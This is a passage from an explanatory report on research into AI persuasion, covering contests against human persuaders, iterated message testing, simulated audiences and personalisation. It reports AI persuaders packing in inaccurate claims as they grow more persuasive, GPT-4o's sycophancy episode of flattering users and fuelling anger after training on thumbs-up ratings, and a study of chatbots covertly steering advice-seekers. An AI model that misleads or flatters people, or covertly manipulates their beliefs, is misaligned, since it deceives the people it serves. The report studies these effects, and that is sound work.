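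The rules of the contest also slowed the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and the persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply, so they had to write every message from scratch while the target waited. In an ordinary text campaign, a volunteer could keep a file of prepared paragraphs and send 300 words on waiting times as quickly as any machine. Those paragraphs might not answer what the voter had just said, and nobody has tested how well they would do. Some of the machine's measured speed advantage may therefore exist only because the human persuaders could not send prepared text.

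### Confidence, stories and other explanations

Liu and colleagues proposed instead that AI systems persuade people by sounding certain. In their study, which some later work cites under the name of another author, Schoenegger, each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions while chatting with a persuader. The persuader argued for the right answer on about half the questions and for the wrong answer on the rest. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for.

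Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, argued for on 67.5% of the questions, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was wider for wrong answers, which quiz takers chose 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for them and 35.4% when humans did. Persuaders arguing for right answers had less room to raise scores, because people who took the quiz alone already got 70% of the answers right. In a second study, the model DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than humans only when arguing for wrong answers.

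Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis to find out why Claude did better. This method multiplies the difference between two persuaders on some feature by the strength of the link between that feature and the result. One feature was the use of "maximizers", words of complete certainty such as "absolutely" and "definitely". Claude used them more often, and quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used more of them. The estimated effect is about 1.5 points out of a total lead of between 7 and 8. In the analysis that included five features at once, only maximizers had a statistically significant effect.

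The study is at least as consistent with length being the main reason for Claude's lead as with certainty. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans wrote 14. In the same five-feature analysis, the estimated effect of word count was 4.8 points, more than three times that of maximizers. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9, so the true effect could be zero. Word count is still a better candidate for the main cause than maximizers, whose effect was measured more precisely but is much smaller.

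Two later results count against confident language as the explanation for the AI's lead. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 2026, they found that the AI systems used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders, and that adjusting for words of certainty and doubt did not shrink the AI's lead.

The human persuaders' choice of strategy probably explains little of the AI's lead. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the target's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI was 6.0 points ahead of them. So a persuader who switched from stories to facts would probably gain little unless she could also write much more.

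### Getting people to act

Campaigns and charities usually want votes, signatures or donations, and attitude ratings are only a substitute for these. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Others talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and a control group chatted about something else.

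The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The first version of the paper reported a difference of 10.8 pence, which is the figure in Clark's newsletter. Claude persuaded slightly more people to give than the canvassers did, but most of the difference came from donors giving larger amounts.

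This lead is much larger than the ones for attitudes, but the experiment can't show that speed caused it, because it had no slowed version of the AI. Claude's instructions were also different. They told it to explain what individual donations achieve, instead of giving general information about the issue. The targets rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, with the largest difference on helping them make a concrete plan, which was not in Claude's instructions. These ratings don't identify the cause either, because people who had just decided to give may have looked back more favorably on the whole conversation.

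A separate study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), gives a stronger reason for doubt. It tested AI persuaders on 14,779 British adults, without any human competitors. The systems tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects from proportional representation to the treatment of pigs, and a signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address on a separate website. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

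The second experiment compared eight strategies. Providing facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. People who felt they had learned more from a conversation changed their attitudes more, but they were no more likely to sign.

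A possible reason is that the two tasks involve different people. The AI changed attitudes mostly among those who did not already support the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who did. A short request to sign now is enough for someone who has long thought that farmers keep pigs in cruel conditions, and she doesn't need more statistics about pig crates.

Across the strategies, the effects on attitudes and on signing had a correlation of only 0.18. The researchers conclude that studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. The warning is fair, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, because with only eight strategies the true value could easily be anywhere from −0.60 to 0.79. The low ranking of the information strategy is stronger evidence. An AI system's advantage in claims appears to help it change minds but may do much less to make people act, so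 the donation result needs a separate explanation.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the targets from their four persuasion experiments again. In the first three, 2,782 people rated the same policies once more, a median of ten months after their conversations:

| | Effect right after the conversation (pp) | Effect at follow-up (pp) |
|---|---|---|
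| AI systems | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |

Only the AI's remaining effect was clearly different from zero. Its lead over the humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 (interval 0.5 to 2.4). In the donation experiment, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and detected no effect from either kind of persuader.

The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, meaning they had not committed in advance to how they would run and analyse it. This left more room to choose, even unintentionally, the analysis that would give the neatest result. They limited that freedom by reusing the statistical models they had registered for the original experiments.

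The follow-up also offers some evidence on whether rapid messages work by keeping people from thinking them through. Psychologists have found that attitudes people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, so if the AI had merely overwhelmed its targets, its effect should have faded faster than the humans' did. The AI kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders kept 5%, which Hackenburg and colleagues take as evidence against that explanation. But the comparison is too uncertain to be strong evidence. If the original effects are treated as exact, the intervals run from about 3% to 26% for the AI and from below zero to 26% for the humans, so either side could have kept the larger share.

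### Is persuasion by facts good news?

In *Language models are persuasive*, the Sheffield psychologist Tom Stafford took comfort from two 2025 studies that had already pointed to facts and evidence. He thinks they show that language models persuade people the way anyone else does, by citing evidence and making arguments rather than with magic words, and that facts matter more than psychological techniques. He made the same point about the 2026 experiments in a comment quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026). If persuasion requires evidence, he argued, then reality limits what anyone can talk people into.

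This counts against the idea of a machine that can make anyone believe anything. A voter who changes her mind about health spending after hearing a dozen relevant facts is responding to them as she should. But false claims can persuade too. In Bloomberg, the columnist Parmy Olson compared the chatbots' method to the "Gish gallop", the debating tactic of making claims faster than anyone can check them. According to Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, she pointed out that GPT-4o became less accurate when researchers told it to concentrate on information. Its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. At 62%, a conversation with 25 claims would contain nine or ten inaccurate ones.

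The 2026 experiments support her more than Stafford. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 against 0.75). Inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and they made people feel just as well informed. Targets could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the target's sense that the persuader had made things up was only 0.05.

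Stafford expects this to correct itself, because people will stop trusting models that prove unreliable. The quiz by Liu and colleagues offers some support. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with every question, mostly when arguing for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they went along with Claude on 60.5% of later questions, compared with 72.6% otherwise. But they could tell Claude was wrong only because they already knew the answer, and a voter who reads an invented figure for hospital waiting times has usually never seen the real one.

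## How does a persuasion system improve by trial and error, and how fast can it?

Much of the AI systems' lead over human persuaders seems to come from fitting more claims into a conversation, but people will only read so much. Trial and error could improve a system in another way, by finding messages of the same length that persuade more people.

Suppose the campaign in the opening example wants a better message about hospital waiting times. One cycle of iterated optimisation has four steps:

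1. The system drafts variants, say 100 versions of the message. Some give figures, while others tell a patient's story or attack the rival's record.
2. The campaign obtains a feedback signal for each version. It might show every version to a different group of 1,000 people, who then rate their support for the policy from 0 to 100.
3. The campaign keeps the version with the highest average rating, or retrains the system on the results so that it writes more messages like the successful ones.
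4. The system drafts new variants from what the campaign has kept, and the cycle starts again.

An AI system can finish the drafting in minutes, so the time and cost of a cycle depend mostly on the feedback. A campaign can get feedback from live tests on people, as here, or from a reward model that predicts how people would react. It can also use simulated people, which are language models instructed to answer as a particular kind of voter would. Predictions and simulations take seconds instead of the days a live test takes, but they may not match people's real reactions.

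### How much a campaign gains by picking the best message

The gain from testing messages depends on how much their true effects vary, measured by the standard deviation, σ. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of 10 messages beats the average message by about 1.5σ, the best of 100 by about 2.5σ, and the best of 10,000 by about 3.9σ. This multiple of σ, written E(n) for n messages, grows slowly because exceptionally good messages are rare.

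The campaign sees only average ratings, which depend on who happened to be in each group as well as on the messages' true effects. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of 1,000 ratings has a typical error, s, of 25/√1,000 = 0.79 points. The message with the highest score is usually both good and lucky in who rated it, so its score tends to be higher than its true effect.

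Because of these errors, scores vary more than true effects do. Their standard deviation is √(σ² + s²), so the winner's score is on average E(n) × √(σ² + s²) above the mean. Only a fraction of that lead, σ²/(σ² + s²), is real. Multiplying the two gives the formula:

expected gain = E(n) × σ² / √(σ² + s²)

Suppose σ is 1 pp. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.625) = 1.27 pp, and the best of 100 messages scores about 3.2 pp above average. About 62% of that lead is real, so the campaign gains about 2.0 pp from a test on 100,000 people. Testing 10,000 messages in the same way would gain about 3.0 pp but require ten million people, roughly a fifth of Britain's registered voters. At 10,000 conversations a day, a system would finish the smaller test in ten days and the larger one in nearly three years.

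Writing more messages can reduce a campaign's expected gain if the number of people judging them stays the same. If 100,000 people judge 10,000 messages, each message gets only ten ratings and the ranking is mostly luck. The expected gain falls to 0.5 percentage points, a quarter of the gain from testing 100 messages. The campaign could do better by dropping weak messages early and showing the promising ones to more people. Even then, extra messages help only if enough people are available to judge them.

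### How much real messages vary

The example assumed that σ is 1 pp, and the best evidence on the real figure comes from election advertising. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers 146 experiments from the 2018 and 2020 American elections, in which 51 campaigns tested 617 video ads, all supporting Democrats, on more than 500,000 people. People watched either an ad or an unrelated public service film, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The dataset contains every such test that the campaigns ran through one company, Swayable, so it includes the disappointing results that often go unpublished.

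| Elections | Average effect of an ad (pp) | Standard deviation of true effects, σ (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

With σ at 0.3 pp, as in the presidential race, testing 100 messages on 100,000 people gains only about 0.3 pp instead of 2.0. The gain shrinks faster than σ because the errors in the test stay just as large. Still, that gain makes the chosen ad about a third more effective than the average one.

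The researchers also checked whether anyone could have picked the good ads without a test. Assistants coded each ad for features that academics and campaigners believe make ads work, such as its tone, the emotions it appealed to, its use of facts and who delivered the message. The results changed from one election to the next. Only one of 39 comparisons gave a consistent and statistically significant result. Pushier ads made candidates better liked in both sets of 2020 races, but this finding did not hold for vote choice.

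This partly supports the argument from speed. If rules of thumb fail, campaigns have to test, and the one that tests fastest has an advantage. But if what works changes between elections, a system can't accumulate techniques that keep working, and a reward model trained on the last campaign may make poor predictions in the next one.

Hewitt and colleagues used simulations to estimate how many extra votes a campaign would gain by testing its ads. They assumed that an ad costs $15,000 to make, that each person in a test costs $2.50, and that untested television advertising wins one vote for every $200. Under these assumptions, testing would increase the advantage of better-funded campaigns. A campaign with $1 million to spend would gain about 1,600 extra votes from testing, an increase of roughly a third. A campaign with $5 million would gain about 15,200, an increase of roughly 60%, because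 it could afford better tests and would show the winning ad more often.

A language model can draft a written message for almost nothing, so the $15,000 for one ad could instead pay for 6,000 more people in the tests. But testing still costs $2.50 per person, so testing 100 messages on 1,000 people each costs $250,000, and testing 10,000 messages that way costs $25 million.

The simulations also assume that an ad that does twice as well as another in a survey would do twice as well on television. Nobody has properly tested this. The effects are also much smaller outside surveys. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives a conversion factor of about 100, so an ad that shifts vote choice by 1.5 points in a survey would shift it by about 0.015 points outside one. The errata also lowered the 2018 value of σ from 1.5 to 1.4.

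### Breeding new messages from the winners

A campaign can gain more by starting another round from the winning message. Suppose the best message about waiting times opens with a nurse describing an overcrowded ward. The system writes 100 new versions with different figures and endings. If these are on average as good as the original, the second round starts 2.0 pp ahead, and picking the best of them could add another 2.0. Two rounds of testing on 200,000 people in total would gain about 3.9 pp, more than the 3.0 pp from a single test on ten million.

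This works only if new versions keep the winner's strengths and still differ enough for some to be better. Here is the total gain from three rounds, each with 100 messages and 1,000 people per message, under different assumptions:

| Assumption about new versions | Round 1 (pp) | Round 2 (pp) | Round 3 (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They keep all of the winner's lead and vary as much as before | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
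| They keep half the lead and vary as much as before | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| They keep all the lead, but σ halves each round | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Animal breeding depends on the same conditions: a trait must pass to the offspring, and the herd must still vary. A message can lose its lead when it is rewritten if it worked only because of a particular pairing of story and figure. Variation can run out if each new set of messages resembles the last winner more closely. When the spread in the messages' true effects (σ) falls from 1 pp to 0.5 pp, the gain from a round drops by two thirds, because the messages differ less and the test is no better at telling them apart. The campaign then has to recruit more people for the test or ask the system for stranger ideas, most of which will be worse. Further improvement also requires the audience to keep reacting as it did in earlier rounds.

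*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) tried this method on language models. Its researchers bred debating strategies over 20 generations and used tournament ratings to pick the strongest. In one set-up, higher-rated strategies also did better on test questions, with a correlation of 0.89. Models can play such tournaments at machine speed, but with human judges and ten days per round, 20 generations would take more than six months.

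### What improved persuasion in the largest experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study is the largest test so far of ways to improve an AI persuader. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Hackenburg and colleagues compared several changes on the same scale:

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (pp) |
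|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on successful conversations | 0.3 (could be zero) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to persuade | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

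Larger models were more persuasive, but gaining a percentage point or two by increasing size takes much more computing power. Among commercial models, the trend was 0.3 pp for each tenfold increase in computing power, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.2 pp the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI has not published what it changed, so nobody outside the company can say which part of the post-training made one version more persuasive.

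The researchers trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues, but surprisingly this did not make the models more persuasive. The likely reason is that a single conversation is a very noisy test. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots that covertly steer people who ask for advice, the shifts in belief had standard deviations of 21 and 22 points. With that much noise, if conversations differ in true quality by only 1 pp, the best-scoring tenth would be less than 0.1 pp better than average, and the models would mostly have been copying conversations with people who were easy to persuade.

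The reward model learned from the same kind of noisy ratings, but from about six times as many conversations, including unsuccessful ones, so it could learn patterns across many targets. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, level with the older GPT-4o. Someone with a modest budget could run a model of that size without commercial developers' safeguards.

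Commercial models improved less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar. If all twelve possible replies about waiting times make nearly the same point, choosing among them achieves little. The reward model compared only replies written under the same instruction, so the researchers think choosing across different strategies would work better. The 0.6 pp figure may therefore understate what the method can do.

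They also looked at the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, instruction, training and personalisation. These had an effect of 15.9 percentage points (pp), compared with 9.4 pp on average. Among people who initially disagreed, the effect was 26.5 pp instead of 15.2 pp. This large improvement came from choosing among methods the study had already tried, so it doesn't show that another round would add as much.

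Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. In those 500 conversations, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims in open models by 2.2 percentage points, and the newer GPT-4o's share was 12.5 points lower than the older version's. The likely reason is that the methods that produced more claims also produced more mistakes, which the feedback signal did not penalise. The mistakes themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because a version of Llama explicitly told to invent facts was no more persuasive.

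### Replacing people with simulations

If a simulated audience were accurate enough, a campaign could test messages without waiting for people to respond. The required accuracy follows from the selection formula. The expected gain also equals E(n) × σ × r, where r is the correlation between the messages' scores and their true effects. For the live test of 100 messages, r was 0.78. Because a simulated audience can score 10,000 drafts cheaply, it would match the live test's gain of 2.0 pp with an r of only 0.51, assuming σ is 1 pp.

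Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a much higher correlation of 0.85 between the effects GPT-4 predicted and the real ones. They collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects, asked GPT-4 to answer as representative samples of Americans would, and compared the simulated answers between conditions, as they would have with real people. GPT-4's predictions were as good as human forecasters' or better. According to the published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, many of the studies appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised those results.

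That figure covers experiments on many different subjects, and predicting which experiments have large effects is easier than ranking 100 versions of one message. If the versions varied only a quarter as much as the effects in the archive, and the prediction errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall from 0.85 to about 0.37, and picking the best of 10,000 drafts would gain about 1.4 pp. Errors might also be smaller among similar messages, so this is only an illustration of why 0.85 may not carry over.

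Even a correlation of 0.37 would help if the campaign used simulated people to choose which messages to test on real ones. The system could draft 10,000 messages, keep the 100 with the best simulated scores and test those on 100,000 people. By the same calculation, the expected gain would be about 2.8 pp, nearly as much as from a live test on ten million. Machine speed probably helps more here than anywhere else in the cycle, because fast drafting and a mediocre simulation together replace most of the human volunteers.

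Two other papers support this combined approach. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, a 2026 conference paper, calls simulated responses an unreliable substitute for people and proposes adding model predictions to randomised experiments as an extra measurement. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), language models forecast 3,068 effects from 39 papers. The models saw only the research plans, and the results were released after their training data ended. Their errors were small, and their estimates of their own uncertainty were about right. A campaign could use such estimates to decide which messages most need a live test.

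Simulations are much worse at copying particular people. A digital twin is a language model that answers as one named individual, using what researchers know about that person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that detailed personal information helped, but that twins' answers correlated with their originals' only about as strongly as height does with intelligence. An earlier study had reported a much higher figure because it compared answers across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure by predicting that everyone prefers shorter hospital queues to higher taxes, which is true of nearly all voters, even if it can't predict which ones feel differently.

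Newer models have not removed the problem. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia and Sharma (2026) gave models people's backgrounds and past survey answers and tested them on the same people's later answers. The models matched the overall distribution of answers better than they matched individuals' answers, and did worst on subjective questions and unusual responses. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern in personality questionnaires. Models often achieved a low average error by staying close to what most people answer, and GPT-4 was only a partial exception.

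These failures matter less for choosing one message for everyone than for choosing a different message for each voter. A campaign that wants the best message on average needs only the average reaction, which simulated people predict fairly well. The three sources of feedback compare as follows:

| Source | Time per score | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live test on 1,000 people | Days | About $2,500 at the price for testing ads | Measures real attitudes directly, with an error of about 0.8 points |
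| Reward model | Seconds | Very little per score, after tens of thousands of rated conversations | Good enough to add 2.3 pp to open models and 0.6 pp to commercial ones |
| Simulated people | Seconds to minutes | Very little per score | Good for average effects across experiments, poor for individuals, and uncertain for similar messages |

### Training against a simulated opponent

Some researchers use simulated people to train a persuader as well as to choose its messages. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated targets and measured the targets' internal state after every turn. The persuader therefore learned which replies had helped, which a single result at the end would not have shown. Real voters can't be measured this way, because they would have to fill in a questionnaire after every message.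 Cheng (2025) found in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, made even small models significantly more persuasive in his test environments.

A persuader that practises on simulated people may learn what works on the simulation rather than on real people. If the simulated voter gives in whenever she hears three statistics in a row, the system will quickly learn to recite statistics, and more practice will only reinforce the habit. *PersuaRL* (2026), a study of insurance sales conversations, describes a related problem called reward circularity, in which the same models train a system and then judge its success. Its designers tried to avoid this by using rewards only to choose which expert modules should advise the system, and by training the part that writes replies on existing human-approved examples.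 Human raters also preferred the results, though a favourable rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a persuader through several rounds with real people. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest with their 2025 reward model, but completed only one round, which took about five months. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one commercial round at Meta, where researchers trained a reward model, used it to retrain a model that writes ads, and then ran an A/B test, which randomly shows different versions to different users. Both studies show that one round is feasible, but it is unknown whether gains keep adding up over five or ten rounds.

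### When the system learns to please people instead

In April 2025, OpenAI had trouble with a misleading feedback signal after changing how it trained GPT-4o. During training, OpenAI scored the model's responses with several reward signals and adjusted the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's early view, given in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that the thumbs ratings and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding this behaviour in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

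More testing of the same kind would not have helped, because the tests had the same problem. A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measured results were good. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about a day later.

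The thumbs-up signal used for GPT-4o would be especially bad for a system meant to persuade. A voter who opposes more hospital spending is likely to give a thumbs-up to a system that agrees with her. A campaign that selected messages by approval could therefore end up confirming the views it wanted to change. In the formula, r would be negative, and testing more messages would make the result worse.

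Attitude ratings are a better signal, but in the petition experiments the strategies that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that got signatures. Ratings taken straight after a conversation also don't measure how long the change lasts. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effects of some arguments last longer than others, a system that learns from immediate ratings won't learn which ones do. If it waited a month for each set of ratings, it would complete at most twelve rounds a year, however fast it wrote.

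After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let testers' doubts block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and planned an extra trial phase with volunteers for some updates. Both checks depend on people using the model and thinking about its answers, which takes as long as it did before.

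## Does adapting to the individual give a machine an edge?

Testing messages on thousands of people finds the one that works best on average, but a different message may work better on the voter in the opening example. The campaign's file might describe her as a 52-year-old teaching assistant with no party loyalty. If the system uses that file to choose its arguments before the chat starts, it is personalising from a stored profile. If she then mentions that her father spent a night on a hospital trolley, and the system drops its statistics and asks about him, it has become a closed-loop persuader, meaning that it chooses each step based on her earlier responses. The difference is like that between a heating timer, which is set in advance using what someone knows about the household, and a thermostat, which keeps reacting to the room's temperature.

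### When a profile can help

A profile helps only if people respond differently to the same message. If an argument about waiting times moved every voter by 5 points, knowing a voter's age and job would be useless. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) note in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* that many earlier studies found political messages move people in broadly similar ways whatever their demographic traits.

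The formula for picking the best of several messages can be adapted to a single voter:

expected gain = E(n) × τ × r

The new term, τ, is the standard deviation of an argument's effect from one voter to the next, and r now reflects how well the system predicts this voter's responses. Suppose a campaign has ten arguments that work equally well on average, and τ is 1 pp. A system that perfectly predicted this voter's response to each argument would gain about 1.5 pp over choosing at random. If her profile allowed only weak predictions (r = 0.3), the gain would be about 0.5 pp. These inputs are invented, but the second figure is close to the 0.4 pp that Hackenburg and colleagues measured for personalisation in 2025.

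Learning to make such predictions takes a lot of data. In the earlier example, a fair test of two messages that differ by 1 pp took about 7,000 conversations. To find out whether the gap between the messages is 1 pp wider among parents than among other voters, the campaign has to compare two gaps, each measured on half the sample. That takes four times as many conversations, or about 28,000. A system that holds 10,000 a day could finish in three days, but it would learn about only one trait and one pair of messages.

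### Debates with GPT-4

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated online against another person or GPT-4. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), describes the format. Each participant argued an assigned side, with four minutes for an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. The 30 topics ranged from whether to keep the penny in circulation to whether colleges should consider race in admissions. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In some debates, one side could see the opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

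Compared with ordinary human opponents, GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of leaving people in greater agreement with it (interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds of 1.812 to 1 mean that, when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812/2.812).

This result mixes two advantages, because GPT-4 was a different kind of debater and had more information. The effect of personalisation is the difference between GPT-4 with the information and GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues first reported that difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04), but they corrected a calculation error in an *Author Correction* in September 2026. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (P = 0.07). By the same conversion, the informed version would win about 60% of the contests that were not tied, with an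 interval from 49% to 69%.

A P-value of 0.07 is only slightly weaker evidence than 0.04, so the correction matters less than the width of the interval. Only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the study can't distinguish a very large benefit from none.

Human debaters did not clearly benefit from the same information. In the 2024 version, people whose human opponent had it tended to harden in their views, although this could easily have been chance (P = 0.38). The debaters had only four minutes to read a profile, think of an argument that suited it and type it out, so they might have done better with more time.

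It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the profiles. Salvi told PsyPost that his team had found no linguistic "fingerprints" showing that personalisation changed how GPT-4 sounded. GPT-4 may have chosen different arguments and expressed them in the same style. Or the profiles may have made little difference, and the version that had them did better partly by chance.

### Messages written to order

Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from personalisation when GPT-4 wrote a single message of about 200 words. Participants first gave their demographic and political details, and software put these into GPT-4's instructions so that it could write a message for each person on the spot. Some people received a message tailored to their real details, some a message tailored to false ones, and some an untargeted message that GPT-4 wrote without any details. The effects below are in percentage points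 relative to a control group:

| Issue | Real details | Untargeted | False details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the untargeted messages did slightly better than the tailored ones, but the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.226). On China and NATO, the tailored messages were clearly worse. Each extra detail used for tailoring added only an estimated 0.13 percentage points (P = 0.20), and messages based on nine details did not clearly do better than messages based on one.

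Hackenburg and Margetts offer three possible explanations. The best argument for a policy may depend on the policy rather than the listener. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what different groups believe. Or its training may have pushed it towards each group's most common opinion, so that it treated Democrats, for example, as though they all agreed. A message written as though a 52-year-old teaching assistant must worry about her pension could put her off if she doesn't.

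In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), the researchers note that they tested one model and one way of instructing it, and they expect other experiments to find an advantage. They do not conclude that personalisation fails.

Several other studies have found that personalization gives a machine an advantage. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, report seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants in total. ChatGPT wrote messages about consumer products and climate action to match people's personality, political ideology or moral foundations (the values, such as fairness or loyalty, they use to judge right and wrong). The matched messages were significantly more influential than unmatched ones, although ChatGPT had received only one short instruction naming the trait.

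*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political ads matched to personality were slightly more persuasive. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that such ads kept an advantage even when people saw a pop-up warning.

In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (2026), Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues used GPT-4o to discuss transgender rights with Americans in terms of each person's own moral outlook. The conversations as a whole had a significant positive effect, but this doesn't show how much of the effect came from matching the arguments to people's values.

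Other political studies offer weaker evidence that tailoring helps. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tried to change Americans' views on immigration and school education. Neither tailored messages nor interactive conversations were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. A 2023 study by Tappin and colleagues, which Hackenburg and Margetts call the most extensive evaluation of microtargeting up to then, found that microtargeting had a significant advantage, but the advantage depended on the issue.

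### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they compare tailored messages with different things. On NATO, messages tailored to people's real details did 2.75 points worse than untargeted messages, but 4.66 points better than messages tailored to false details. A researcher who made only the second comparison would have concluded that personalisation works very well, but that comparison mainly shows that a badly matched message does harm.

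The studies also use different kinds of information. Age, sex and party are rough clues to what someone cares about, while answers to a questionnaire on moral values are more direct evidence. Two 52-year-old teaching assistants may disagree about whether fairness or loyalty matters more. But a campaign is much more likely to know their ages than their answers to such a questionnaire, so personalising by moral values is harder to carry out, though more promising.

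The studies also measure different outcomes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, lists higher perceived persuasiveness as one benefit of matching political ads to personality, but people can find an ad persuasive without changing their minds. Product advice may also be easier to tailor than political argument, because few people have spent years defending the products they buy.

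Tailoring can also change how good a message is overall, not just how well it fits the reader. Suppose a system writes a warm message about nurses' pay for agreeable voters and a blunt one for everyone else. If the agreeable voters respond better, the warm message may be more persuasive in general, and the other voters might have preferred it too. Distinguishing better fit from a better message requires showing both messages to both groups.

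The survey suggests asking which kind of personalisation works best and by how much, rather than whether it works at all. A system with a profile can ignore it whenever tailoring would hurt, so with perfect judgment it would never do worse than a system without one. GPT-4 did worse with profiles on China and NATO, so it was tailoring badly on those topics. Better models might avoid such mistakes, but they would gain much only if voters also respond differently from one another.

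### Replying to what the target says

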